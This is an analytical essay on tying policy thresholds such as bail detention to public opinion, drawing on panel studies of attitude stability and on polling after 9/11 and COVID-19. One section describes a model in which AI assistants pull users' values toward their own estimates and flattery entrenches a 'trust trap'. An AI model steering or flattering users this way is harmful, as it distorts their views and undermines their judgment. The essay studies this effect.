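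A system that ignored this effect could repeatedly reverse its own changes. Suppose a county asks residents every year whether courts should detain more people, and its software raises detention if most say yes and lowers it if most say no. In the first year 60% say yes, so detention rises to roughly the level residents wanted. The next year only 30% say yes, and the software treats this as a change in values and cuts detention. A year later 60% want more again, though nobody has changed their mind about the right level at any point.

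The county can avoid the problem by asking about the level itself. Stevenson and Mayson, for example, ask how many days in jail are as bad as a robbery. Their question does not mention current policy, so a change in policy gives people no direct reason to change their answer. Asking people to choose between specific policies, such as those on a menu a council might use, has a similar advantage.

People also react to who is in power. Van Hauwaert and colleagues studied American opinion on education, health, welfare and environmental spending from 1973 to 2019. Demand for all four tended to rise and fall together. About half of this shared movement came from changes in how much spending people preferred, and about half was a reaction to total social spending. Apart from any reaction to spending, demand also fell under Democratic presidents and rose under Republican ones. Software that followed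 these polls would partly be following the result of the last presidential election.

Opinion on immigration shows how quickly such answers can reverse. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans who wanted less immigration rose from 41% in 2023 to 55% in 2024. It then fell to 30% in June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office promising mass deportations, and was 29% a year later. This pattern fits the thermostat but doesn't test it, because some people may have changed their preferred level and others may have reacted to the president. Weights that an agency fixed in 2024 would have been far from public opinion within a year. Gallup recorded an even higher share wanting less immigration, 65%, in both 1993 and 1995.

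The level of punishment people want also depends partly on how much crime there is. Jennings, Farrall and colleagues (2017), in *Penal Populism and the Public Thermostat*, combined more than 2,000 British survey results from 1938 to 2013 into a single index of how punitive the public was. They found that the index followed the crime rate and changes in imprisonment were associated with changes in the index.

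A bail system that tracked such an index could count the same crime wave twice. When crime rises and analysts recalibrate the risk model, more defendants exceed the detention threshold even if it stays the same. If the county also lowers the threshold because residents have become more punitive, it responds to the same rise again. The county should change the threshold only if people have changed their view of how bad a detention is compared with a crime. Pollsters can't distinguish that change from a reaction to the news by asking a general question about whether courts are tough enough.

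Jennings and colleagues argue that public support for punishment follows crime rates. They also describe a rival view, held by Katherine Beckett among others, that the public has a lasting taste for punishment that is only weakly connected to crime. If the rival view is right, software that followed public demand would keep increasing punishment and seldom reduce it. If Jennings and colleagues are right, the software would also reduce punishment when crime falls. A county could check whether support for punishment in its own surveys falls with crime before using those surveys to change a threshold.

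### Systems that shape the opinion they follow

In the DeepMind model, influence also runs from the assistant to its user. The assistant pulls the user's values towards its own estimate with a strength α, while the user learns from a changing environment at a rate w. The user's values end up behind the environment by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant, the lag would be v / w. In the researchers' default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If λ rises to 0.5, the assistant adds only 20% to the lag.

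However, the gap between the assistant and the user is still v / λ for any α. An auditor who compared the system with current opinion would find the same gap whether or not the system was holding opinion back. In one simulation of a sudden change, users under a strong pull stayed far from the new conditions and kept using their assistants heavily, because user and assistant were out of date together. The researchers call this a "trust trap". Flattery can make it worse, since a user who feels understood has less reason to notice that the assistant's picture of them is out of date.

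There is some evidence that conversation with AI changes people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarises an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another, by Costello and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That change was for the better, but AI's influence could also entrench a mistake.

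*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for the effect across a whole population. Language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and then learn from what the users write. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The paper presents this as the first real-world evidence of the feedback loop. The evidence is suggestive, but a new version may also change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for. A narrower range of ideas also does not show the lasting false beliefs that the hypothesis predicts.

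A bail tool could influence voters only indirectly. Residents who hear about crimes by released defendants, but never about detainees who would have done no harm, may conclude that the threshold for detention is too high. They may also come to see whatever threshold the county uses as normal. If the county then surveys them and updates the tool with their answers, some of the support for the old threshold will exist because it was already in use.

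This habit would work against the thermostat, since it makes people accept a policy they might otherwise oppose. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger for detention. A county could get some idea by asking the same questions in a similar county that doesn't use the tool. If opinion changes there but not at home, the tool may be the reason.

The DeepMind model comes closest to public policy in an extension where institutions follow average opinion at a rate κ. The speed at which society as a whole changes is then

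outside pressure / [1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ)].

Suppose institutions follow opinion as fast as people learn from their environment, so that κ equals w. Without AI assistants, society changes at half the speed that outside pressure alone would produce. With assistants at the default settings, it changes at a third. The researchers call this "double stagnation", because people hold on to old values and institutions change only after people do. In this model, institutions that follow opinion more closely make change slower. This result assumes that people adapt by learning from their surroundings, which include the institutions, but it shows that responsive government does not fix lock-in if public opinion is stuck.

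The researchers propose weakening the assistant's pull and speeding up its learning whenever the user falls behind the environment. This works well in a simulation because the programmer knows which values suit the new conditions. Nobody has that information in real life, and the researchers accept that designers would need indirect signals. They also warn that rapid adjustment may make a system swing back and forth.

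### The case against constant tracking

A county that solved all these problems and matched its threshold to opinion every month might still govern badly, partly because opinion can move in a direction that a decent government should resist. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish healthy change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that attachment to older values may protect people during harmful change. If a frightened majority turned against a minority, a high learning rate would only make the system carry out the majority's wishes sooner.

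Freedman's story about 1956 has a similar limit. A system that tracked public opinion perfectly would eventually have dropped the values of the 1950s, but it would have enforced them as long as most people held them. The people who wanted change were often a minority, and the system would not have helped them until they had persuaded the majority.

The other reason is that politicians sometimes have to lead. In 1965 Britain's Parliament abolished the death penalty for murder, although polls showed that most of the public wanted to keep it. Public attitudes have since become more liberal. Until the 1970s the Home Office, the ministry in charge of criminal justice, also tried to rely less on prison, with broad support from the main parties. That consensus broke down, and in the 1990s the Conservative Michael Howard and Labour's Tony Blair both advertised how tough they were on crime. The prison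 population of England and Wales doubled between 1980 and 2010. Some scholars call this pandering and others democracy at work. Jennings and colleagues give good evidence that opinion influenced policy, but that evidence cannot show whether politicians were right to follow it.

The argument for leadership does not justify leaving an old weight in place. Members of Parliament who voted against public opinion in 1965 did so openly and could lose their seats for it. A threshold that nobody has reviewed for ten years also departs from public opinion, but no one chose that departure or has to defend it. Officials who want to resist a shift in opinion should be able to say which principle they are protecting. Some principles belong in a constraint that updates do not change, and the law can slow changes to the rest.

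An updating system could therefore propose a new weight and leave the council to adopt or reject it. The county would publish the threshold in use beside the latest estimate of what residents want, and a council that kept a large gap between them would have to explain why. This would be slower than automatic updating, but it would make the policy easier to follow. Wlezien argued that the public can react to policy only if it knows roughly what the policy is. He found the strongest reaction in defence, where he thought budget information was easiest to get. Residents can notice and object to a threshold that moves from 20% to 25% after a public vote, but few would know what to react to if software moved it by a fraction of a point every month.

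## Telling a brief reaction from a lasting preference

A council that compares its threshold with the latest estimate of what residents want has to decide how to respond when that estimate suddenly jumps. The jump may be a brief reaction to an event, or it may be the start of a preference that lasts after the circumstances behind it have passed. The council can't tell which from a poll taken in the week after the event, because the result would be the same in either case.

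### What can lie behind a jump in a poll

Suppose a county asks 1,000 residents every month whether police should be allowed to search bags at railway stations without suspicion. Support has stayed near 40% for years. Then a bomb explodes at a station, and the next poll shows 60% support. Six things could have contributed to the rise.

Sampling error is the easiest explanation to rule out. Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than about 4.4 points between two polls of this size, so it could explain a rise from 40% to 43%, but not one to 60%.

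Some respondents may never have thought about the question. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on policy issues and give answers that vary almost at random. John Zaller argued in 1992 that people put an answer together during the interview from whatever comes to mind, much of it from politicians and the news. Random answers largely cancel out across 1,000 people. After a bombing, though, the same images come to everybody's mind, so people without a settled view may all move in the same direction. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, studied 544 questions from ten surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, and concluded that answers are stable on average over the long run but often unstable in the short run, although on any issue some people hold steady.

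After a bombing, fear or anger could make residents more supportive of bag searches for a few weeks. New information could affect their views for longer. They may learn, for example, that the bomber walked past staff who had no power to open the bag. That will still be true next year, though people may forget it. Some of what they hear after an attack will also be false.

Residents may also have kept the same preference but come to see the threat as greater. Someone who would always have accepted searches if attacks became frequent enough can say no before the bombing and yes after it.

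Finally, people's values may have changed, so that they would now give up more privacy at the same level of danger. Values usually change slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans from 1999 to 2017 and reports changes that were noticeable but not extraordinary. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* covers 11 years and describes a shift towards more social values among people who joined the survey before their fifties. Values seemed to settle after that age. This evidence doesn't rule out sudden changes in values after an attack, but it makes them an unlikely explanation for most of a 20-point rise in one month.

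### A preference for each level of danger

Of these causes, the fixed preference matters most for the design of a system, because the poll result changes even though people's priorities have not. Suppose the county's residents have always held these views:

| Attacks expected | Residents who would accept searches |
|---|---|
| One every 20 years | 40% |
| One every 5 years | 60% |
| One every year | 75% |

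Before the bombing, residents expected one attack every 20 years. Now they expect one every five years, and support for searches has risen to 60%, though their values haven't changed. If the county stores only the 60%, its system will allow searches and keep allowing them after the danger falls, until a later poll corrects it. Storing the whole table lets the system stop allowing searches as soon as the estimated danger returns to the old level, without having to detect a change in values.

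The table also separates a dispute about facts from one about priorities. Police analysts may believe that the danger is still one attack every 20 years, and most residents would oppose searches if they agreed. The county can publish the estimate but should let people challenge it, since the agency that wants the power to search may also be the one that measures the danger.

A detention threshold already works this way for individual defendants. A court can use the ratio D/H to decide whom to detain at every level of risk, so the ratio doesn't need to change when crime rises.

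To fill in the table, pollsters can describe several levels of danger and ask what respondents would accept at each. But people may predict their own reactions badly. A resident who calmly rejects searches even at one attack a year may feel differently after seeing one. The county should therefore ask the same questions again after the bombing. If support at "one attack every 20 years" has moved only from 40% to 42%, most of the jump came from a changed belief about the danger. If it has moved to 58%, the cause is more likely to be emotion, other new information or a change in values, and the county still has to find out whether the change will last.

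### The panel test

To learn whether changes last, researchers need to interview the same people more than once. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, showed how three interviews can separate two accounts of how people answer. Under "settled dispositions", a person's answer at time t is

y_it = U_i + ν_it,

where U_i is person i's fixed tendency and ν_it is a temporary influence, such as this week's news, that leaves no trace. Under "active updating", it is

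y_it = y_i(t−1) + ν_it,

so each new influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer.

Suppose a woman rates her support for searches at 2 out of 7 in the first interview and 6 in the second. If she has a settled disposition, the best guess for the third interview is the average of the two answers, which is 4. If she has updated her view, the best guess is 6, and the first answer adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two predictions in one equation:

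E(y_i3) = α + φβy_i2 + (1 − φ)βy_i1.

E(y_i3) is the expected third answer, and α is a constant shared by everyone. β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the second answer's share of that predictive power. Settled dispositions imply a φ of 0.5, where both earlier answers are equally useful. Active updating implies a φ close to 1, where the first answer adds almost nothing. With α at 0 and β at 1, a φ of 0.6 predicts a third answer of 4.4 for the woman in the example.

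They applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that interviewed three groups of adults three times each, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of the questions. For most of the 183, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of these people, or 129, would have given the new answer again the third time, but 147 did. The difference of about 18 people is less than 1% of the sample. The φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three quarters of the others. Lasting change did not exceed 5% of the sample on any question.

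The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed updating during years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Political views stopped showing updating after age 30. The highest φ was for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, reaching 0.95 in the group whose first two interviews fell on either side of Barack Obama's election. Those respondents hadn't necessarily changed their values, because the question now referred to a different president.

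Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a method that tries to reproduce all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They analysed each question separately for each group of respondents, giving 536 datasets. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. For civil liberties, the settled share was 86%. They also checked the method on gun ownership, where they would expect updating because someone who buys a gun usually still has it two years later, and found updating in all three groups. They advise that when someone changes a survey answer, "the assumption should be that it will not be a permanent change."

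This is a useful default, but the civil liberties questions mostly asked whether people such as atheists, communists and racists should have certain freedoms, and none asked how much liberty respondents would trade for safety. Vaisey and Kiley also note that the rare lasting changes seem to follow major public events. A bombing is such an event, so their default is least reliable after one, which is also when the county most needs it.

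Kustov, Laaker and Reller (2020) examined nine panel surveys and found that attitudes to immigration stayed stable through major economic and political shocks. Gallup's immigration polls swing widely, but Gallup asks about change from the present level, so answers can shift with that level while the underlying attitude stays the same.

### What the panel test can miss

The test can't detect a lasting change in opinion that everyone shares. Suppose a bombing raises every respondent's support for searches by 20 points between the first and second interviews, and the increase never fades. The constant α absorbs the increase because it is the same for everyone. The two earlier answers still predict equally well who will be above or below average in the third interview, so φ stays at 0.5. The test would indicate settled dispositions, even though everyone's support had permanently changed.

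Opinion on marijuana may be a real example of adults changing their minds. Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on legalisation and concluded that most of the recent change came from younger generations replacing older ones. But Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) report in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that support rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. Fewer than one in five American adults comes of age in that time. Even if every new adult favoured legalisation and everyone who died had opposed it, support could not have risen by 25 points unless other adults had also changed their minds.

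Random mistakes in answering look like temporary changes, so they push φ towards 0.5 and can conceal real updating. The interviews are also two years apart, so a fear lasting six months could come and go without appearing in the data.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used longer surveys from five countries, some of which ran for decades. A model that let each person's views follow a gradual trend fitted best for 297 of 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. The changes lasted but were small, about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. If residents' preferred detention thresholds had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a typical resident's threshold would move by about 1.4 points in a decade.

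Lersch therefore disagrees with Kiley and Vaisey mainly about whether adults ever change, and much less about how much. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues tried to settle the matter by measuring how much people change. After they set aside random fluctuation in 609 questions, lasting change within individuals accounted for 9.4% of the remaining variation for the median question, and differences between people accounted for the rest. In the American survey, lasting change made up a smaller share of the variation among college graduates than among other people on more than 80% of questions. A county whose respondents are mostly graduates might therefore underestimate how much its residents' views are changing.

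Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025), in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, proved that the settled dispositions model has a "twin" in which nobody starts with a disposition. In the twin, people base each new answer on the average of all their earlier answers, so chance differences at the start persist. Any given sequence of answers has the same probability under both models, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

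The models predict the same next answer from the same record, so the difference between them doesn't matter for forecasting. Their predictions differ when someone interferes. If a frightening campaign raises a person's first answer by one point, later answers are unaffected under settled dispositions. In the twin model, using the illustrative numbers from Gelastopoulos and colleagues, every later answer is half a point higher on average. An official who concluded from the panel results that a scare campaign would do no lasting harm would be assuming that the twin model is false.

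In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) tested whether six events, including marriage, parenthood and unemployment, changed adults' political opinions on 40 measures in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. He found no substantive effects. The six events did not include going to jail or becoming a victim of crime, which seem more likely to affect how a person weighs liberty against safety.

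It is also hard to tell from panel data who has changed. Keskintürk and colleagues simulated a million populations' views on marijuana and kept the 911 that closely matched the real answers. In some of these, most people had moved slightly, and in others a few people had moved a long way. Even when the researchers knew how a simulated population had changed, they could correctly identify only 36% to 61% of the people whose views had really moved. Whether many people move slightly or a few move a long way matters to a county that uses the median resident's threshold. If every resident's preferred threshold falls by 2 points, so does the median. If a tenth of residents lower theirs by 20 points, the average still falls by 2 points, but the median doesn't change if those residents were already below it.

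### How far to move after one poll

A county can't wait years for panel results every time a poll moves, so it needs a rule for how much of each change to treat as lasting. The economist John Muth published a solution in 1960 for quantities that mix lasting and passing changes. In his model, the public's underlying position shifts by a random amount each period, and each shift is permanent. Each poll also contains a passing disturbance, which includes sampling error and is independent of earlier disturbances. The best estimate of the underlying position is a moving average of the same form as in the DeepMind model, with a weight K on each new poll in place of the learning rate λ.

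The best weight K depends only on q, the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the passing ones:

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2.

To derive the formula, we measure uncertainty as a variance and set the variance of the passing disturbance to 1. Before a new poll, the county's uncertainty about the public's position is P.

1. The best weight on the poll is K = P / (P + 1), so the county relies on the poll more when it knows less.
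2. After the poll, the remaining uncertainty also equals P / (P + 1), which is K.
3. By the next poll, lasting change has added q, so P = K + q.
4. Substituting this into the first step gives K² + qK − q = 0, and the formula is its positive solution.

The table applies the formula to the jump from 40% to 60%.

| q | Weight K | Move after one poll | Move after 12 polls if the jump lasts | Move remaining after three more polls if support drops back at once |
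|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 1.9 points | 14.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 5.4 points | 19.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 0.62 | 12.4 points | 20.0 points | 0.7 points |

If lasting changes have historically been tiny compared with passing ones (q = 0.01), the estimate moves from 40% to 41.9% after the bombing. If the two have been equally large (q = 1), it moves to 52.4%. The low weight helps keep the county from mistaking a brief reaction for a lasting change, but like any slow moving average, it also delays the response to a real one. After a year of monthly polls at 60%, the estimate would be only 54%.

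The county can estimate q from how often past changes reversed. In Muth's model, the correlation between one month's change in the poll and the next month's is −1/(q + 2), which is close to −0.5 when q is 0.01 and about −0.33 when q is 1. Ten years of monthly polls would measure this correlation only to within about 0.15, barely enough to tell these two values apart. The county can't get q from the panel studies either, because individuals' random fluctuations mostly cancel out in a poll of 1,000 people, and the average can shift permanently as generations replace each other, even if no adult changes their mind.

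Using the formula also involves a value judgment. Muth's weight minimises the average squared error, so an estimate that is 5 points too high counts the same as one that is 5 points too low. A county may think one error is worse. It can't give people back the time they spent in jail because of a fear that soon passed, but if it responds too slowly to a lasting demand for more safety, crimes may happen that it could have prevented. To weight the errors differently, officials need a view about liberty and safety, which is what they were trying to estimate.

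### When fear fades over months

Muth's formula works badly for fear that fades slowly, because it treats each month's disturbance as new and independent, and so counts several months of high polls after one bombing as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the bombing raises support by 20 points in the first month without changing anyone's lasting preference, and the effect then shrinks by a fifth each month, to 16 points, then 12.8. With a weight of 0.095, the county's estimate rises by 1.9 points after the first poll and keeps climbing, until it is 5.2 points too high in the seventh month. With a weight of 0.62, it is 14.6 points too high in the second month.

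Statisticians can repair the formula by adding a component for influences that fade gradually, but they then need to know how quickly fear fades. Nepaul and Stern (2026), in *A Dynamic Discrete Choice Approach to Attitude Stability and Constraint*, estimated a similar rate for five British political attitudes, such as trust in members of Parliament. When something pushed one person's attitude away from its usual level, half the effect disappeared in less than five weeks. But they counted shifts that moved everybody at once separately, and for most of the attitudes these made up a substantial part of the variation. A bombing causes a shared shift, so the five-week figure doesn't show how long the fear after one would last. Earlier attacks would provide the best evidence, but they are few and differ from one another.

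Even with the right formula, a county could not immediately tell whether a jump in support was permanent or would fade with fear. In the example, support in the second month would be 60% if the jump was permanent and 56% if fear was fading. That 4-point difference is within the margin of error for a comparison of two polls. By the third month, the difference would be about 7 points, which is large enough to detect. If the effect shrank by only a twentieth each month, the difference would not exceed the margin until the sixth month.

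A larger sample would reduce the sampling error, but it could not show whether the reaction will last, because that depends partly on events that have not yet occurred, such as another attack, a trial, or the government's own response. In the first week, the county can still ask residents how likely they think another attack is, repeat its questions about fixed levels of danger, and arrange to interview the same people again. Their answers would help it interpret the next few polls, but would not settle whether the jump will last.

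### Durability is not authority

So far the county's problem has been to predict which opinions will last. Whether it should follow those opinions is a separate question.

A brief reaction may be right. Suppose a teenager dies in jail while awaiting trial for theft, and residents see the conditions there for the first time. Support for detention drops by 20 points, then recovers over three months as news coverage fades. A system with a low weight would correctly classify the drop as transient and hardly respond. Yet while support was low, residents may have understood what detention does to people better than they did before or after. Similarly, a bombing may draw attention to a real danger that people had ignored.

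A lasting preference may be a prejudice. In 1972, as Kiley and Vaisey note, over 40% of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. The opinion would have passed any reasonable test of durability, and it had no legal force only because the Supreme Court had struck down such laws in 1967. The ruling protected interracial couples by constraining what the law could do, which even a well-designed filter for lasting opinions would not have done.

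The panel evidence makes durability seem an even weaker reason to let a view guide policy. If most adults keep dispositions they formed while growing up, the persistence of a view shows mainly that it is hard to change, not that the people who hold it have examined it. A considered judgment has a better claim to guide policy, even if someone holds it for only a few months.

Durability still matters for practical reasons. A council that changes its rules with every swing in opinion makes the law hard to predict, and it may have jailed people under a policy that most residents no longer support. These are good reasons to be cautious about sudden changes but weaker reasons to keep an existing rule, since giving new polls a low weight protects whatever value the system already holds. If the council set that value in the frightened month after an earlier attack, the filter would preserve that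 fear as the public's settled view and discount later polls showing that residents had calmed down.

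## How opinion on liberty and safety moved after attacks, an epidemic and a bail reform

A county that has to guess how long a public reaction will last can study earlier ones. Pollsters have followed American opinion since the attacks of September 11, 2001, economists surveyed 15 countries during the first ten months of COVID-19, and Siena College polled New Yorkers while their legislature passed a bail reform and then cut it back. In all three cases, officials had to act before anyone could tell which changes in opinion would last.

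### Polls since September 11

Just after the 9/11 attacks, 55% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later 40% said so, as Heimlich reported in *Ten Years After 9/11* (2011). The share had already fallen to 40% by January 2007 and to 27% in 2009, according to Heimlich's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety*, so it rose 13 points before the tenth anniversary. Fear of stronger terrorists doesn't obviously explain the rise, because the share who thought terrorists had become better able to launch a major attack fell from 29% in late 2009 to 23% in August 2011 (Pew Research Center, 2011).

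In *Negative Liberty*, a study of opinion after September 11, the political scientist Darren Davis collects earlier polls that used almost the same words. The table combines them with Pew's figures and leaves out people who gave no opinion, which raises Pew's 55% to 61%.

| When | Thought giving up some liberties necessary |
|---|---|
| April 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing | 53% |
| March 1996 | 32% |
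| April 1997 | 32% |
| Just after September 11, 2001 | 61% |
| 2009 | 29% |
| August 2011 | 43% |

The share fell by 21 points in the eleven months after Oklahoma City. After September 11 it eventually fell further, to a low in 2009 close to its late-1990s level. Roughly 30% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the settled view in quiet times, though different pollsters ran the surveys and the 2011 figure doesn't fit.

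In January 2002, 47% of respondents told Gallup that the government should take all necessary steps to prevent terrorism, even if it violated basic civil liberties. *One Year Later, Concern for Civil Liberty Rising* (Carlson) reports that the share fell to 40% by that summer and 33% in September. By 2011 it was about 25%, which USA Today (2011) described as a drop of almost half since the attacks. Nearly two thirds of that drop had happened by the first anniversary. In 2015 Gallup judged that opinion had not fundamentally changed since then. Most of the reaction on this question thus faded within a year, but it took several more years of polling to show that it had not returned. Gallup may have missed the peak, since its first reading came four months after the attacks.

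A third question gave much higher figures. In 2011 nearly two thirds of Americans thought it was sometimes necessary to sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism, as did just over half in 2015 and 54% in 2021, according to AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021), a report by a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. An official who wanted a number for a policy system in 2011 could have chosen 25%, 40% or 65%, depending on the pollster. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a sacrifice is sometimes necessary and still refuse to let the government take every step it likes. But since the figures differ so much between questions, a change in the answers to one question is better evidence than the level of any of them.

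Part of the change reflects party politics. Between 2007 and 2009, when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush, the share of Republicans who thought Americans would have to give up liberties fell from 51% to 34%, a sharper drop than in the public as a whole. On AP-NORC's question, Democrats' answers hardly changed between 2011 and 2021, while the Republican share fell from 69% to 46%. A change in the party in power can't explain the whole fall, because the Republican share had already dropped to 62% between 2011 and 2015, and Obama was president throughout that period.

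While Americans became less willing to give up liberties, the share who thought torturing suspected terrorists could be justified rose from 43% in 2004 to 53% in 2011, according to Pew polling reported in Global Issues' *U.S.: Poll Tracks Shifts in Public Attitudes Since 9/11* (2011). Despite the decline in willingness to give up liberties, only 32% in 2010 were more worried that anti-terrorism policies restricted liberties too much, while 47% were more worried that the policies did too little to protect the country, according to the Pew Research Center's *Balancing Act*.

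By 2026 pollsters had mostly stopped asking about the trade-off between liberty and safety. The Washington Examiner's *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed* noted that September that many pollsters had stopped updating their questions after doing so for years. Gallup's anniversary survey in August repeated its questions about worry and confidence, but not the one about liberties. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 65% of Americans opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor citizens' electronic communications without a warrant, according to The Standard's *25 years after 9/11 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks*. Because that question concerns only one power, it can't extend any of the older series. To learn whether opinion has settled, a county would have to pay for the same question every year, even when public interest is low.

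### Threat and trust

Fading fear does not explain the decline well, because worry about terrorism fell earlier. For decades Gallup has asked Americans whether they worry that they or a relative will become a victim of terrorism. In the series that Gallup (2026) published for the anniversary, 59% were worried in early October 2001 and 35% in late November, before Gallup first asked about liberties in January 2002. Willingness to violate liberties fell by 14 points between January and September 2002, while worry was 35% in February and 38% in September. Worry also never returned to its April 2000 level of 24%, and it was 37% in August 2026.

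Davis and his colleague Brian Silver could track changes in opinion more closely because they interviewed the same people repeatedly. Their first round was the National Civil Liberties Survey, conducted after the attacks. They interviewed 679 of its respondents again in the first half of 2003 and 349 in the second half of 2004, and recruited new respondents both times. The table gives the percentage who chose civil liberties over security.

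| Issue | 2001–02 | 2003, same people | 2004, same people | 2004, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties in general | 55% | 50% | 54% | 42% |
| Teachers criticizing American policy | 38% | 50% | 53% | 48% |
| Detaining noncitizens | 51% | 57% | 61% | 62% |
| Wiretapping | 65% | 61% | 67% | 61% |
| Search and seizure | 75% | 77% | 74% | 74% |
| National identity cards | 46% | 42% | 42% | 41% |
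| Guilt by association | 28% | 25% | 25% | 27% |

Davis concludes that support for civil liberties revived. These figures support that conclusion for teachers' speech and the detention of noncitizens, where new and returning respondents agree. On the other issues, opinion had hardly moved since the first round, so there was little support to regain. The general question shows the risk of relying on a panel alone. In 2004, support for liberties was almost unchanged at 54% among returning respondents, but it was 42% among new ones. People who agree to a third interview may differ from those who drop out, and two earlier interviews may have changed how they answer.

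Many individuals also changed their answers while the averages stayed stable. When Davis sorted people into five bands by how often they chose liberties, only about 41% were in the same band in both of the first two rounds. People at the extremes tended to move towards the middle. Davis interprets this as moderation, though random answering would produce the same pattern.

Concern about another attack on the country declined only slightly, from 85% of respondents at least somewhat concerned in the first round to 80% of returning respondents in 2004. Changes in a person's concern had no detectable effect on changes in that person's answers about liberties. Trust in government was a better explanation. People who trusted the government more were more willing to give up liberties later, and between 2003 and 2004, people whose trust fell moved towards favouring liberty. This evidence is only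 suggestive, because the change in trust had no clear effect between the first two rounds and the later result comes from 275 people.

This fits what Davis and Silver (2004) found in the first round, in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*. Among people who trusted the federal government, those who feared another attack were much more willing to give up liberties than those who did not, but fear made little difference among people who distrusted it. This is reasonable, because a new police power improves safety only if the police use it well.

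The finding complicates storing what people would accept at each level of danger. Residents who would accept bag searches under a police chief they trust may refuse them under the next one, even if the danger stays the same. The county should therefore measure trust along with danger. It also has a reason not to let powers that residents granted to one set of officials pass automatically to their successors.

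Many first-round opinions also shifted when interviewers presented a counterargument. Among those who opposed detaining suspected noncitizens indefinitely, 43% moved towards security when asked to suppose that detention would prevent other crimes. Among those who favoured it, 42% moved towards liberty when asked to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time. Opponents of racial profiling were firmer, and 70% did not change their position. Someone who designs a detention rule from such a survey should therefore find out how firmly people hold their answers.

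### Reactions to other attacks

In a 2023 meta-analysis of more than 300 studies, the political scientist Amélie Godefroidt found that terrorism tends to make people more hostile to outsiders, more conservative and more supportive of their leaders, but that the average effects are small. These averages suggest that the jump in opinion after September 11 was unusually large, but a county can't use them to predict the effect of a particular attack, because they combine many kinds of attack.

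Support for the authorities does not always rise after an attack either. In September 2001, 88% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that the government would protect them from terrorism. In December 2015, days after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, confidence was 55%, down from 67% in June. If trust affects how much liberty people will give up, the two attacks could have pushed opinion in different directions. In August 2026 confidence was again 55%, but it was 78% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats under a Republican president. After another attack, the public would therefore probably disagree about whether the government should get any new powers.

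### Week by week through the pandemic

Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, tracked opinion from almost the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, using about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Most came from a weekly survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries, which ran from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. Some people answered more than once, so the weekly responses come from about 300,000 individuals. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms for the health of the whole society in a crisis like the pandemic, and the researchers counted those who answered above 5 as willing.

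In the first weeks of the pandemic, more than 80% of respondents in China were willing to give up some liberty for safety, compared with about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan. As lockdowns took effect and cases dropped, willingness fell by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation by mid-June, which would be about 9 percentage points on the yes-or-no measure. Without a figure from before the pandemic, nobody can say whether opinion had returned to normal.

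To test whether fear was responsible, the researchers used weekly COVID-19 deaths in each respondent's region, because a local surge frightens people for reasons unrelated to their politics. Their measure of fear was "health insecurity", meaning worry about one's own health, other people's health and the hospitals. After allowing for lockdowns and earlier deaths, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in health insecurity made people 10.5 points more likely to sacrifice their own rights. The estimates were 12.9 points for sacrificing privacy and 22.9 points for suspending democratic procedures.

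The study also included an experiment in which a random half of respondents outside China learned how quickly an epidemic grows and what happens to overwhelmed hospitals. The resulting estimate is that a one-standard-deviation increase in fear raises willingness to give up one's own rights by 16 points. That is a large increase in fear. The information raised fear by only 0.13 standard deviations, so it increased willingness by about 2 points.

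For one question, respondents stated how many lives, out of every 100 that COVID-19 would otherwise take in their country, a policy would have to save before they supported it. This is close to an exchange rate between liberty and lives. For tracking the phones of infected people, the average without the extra information was 49 lives. An increase of one standard deviation in fear lowered that average by 11.

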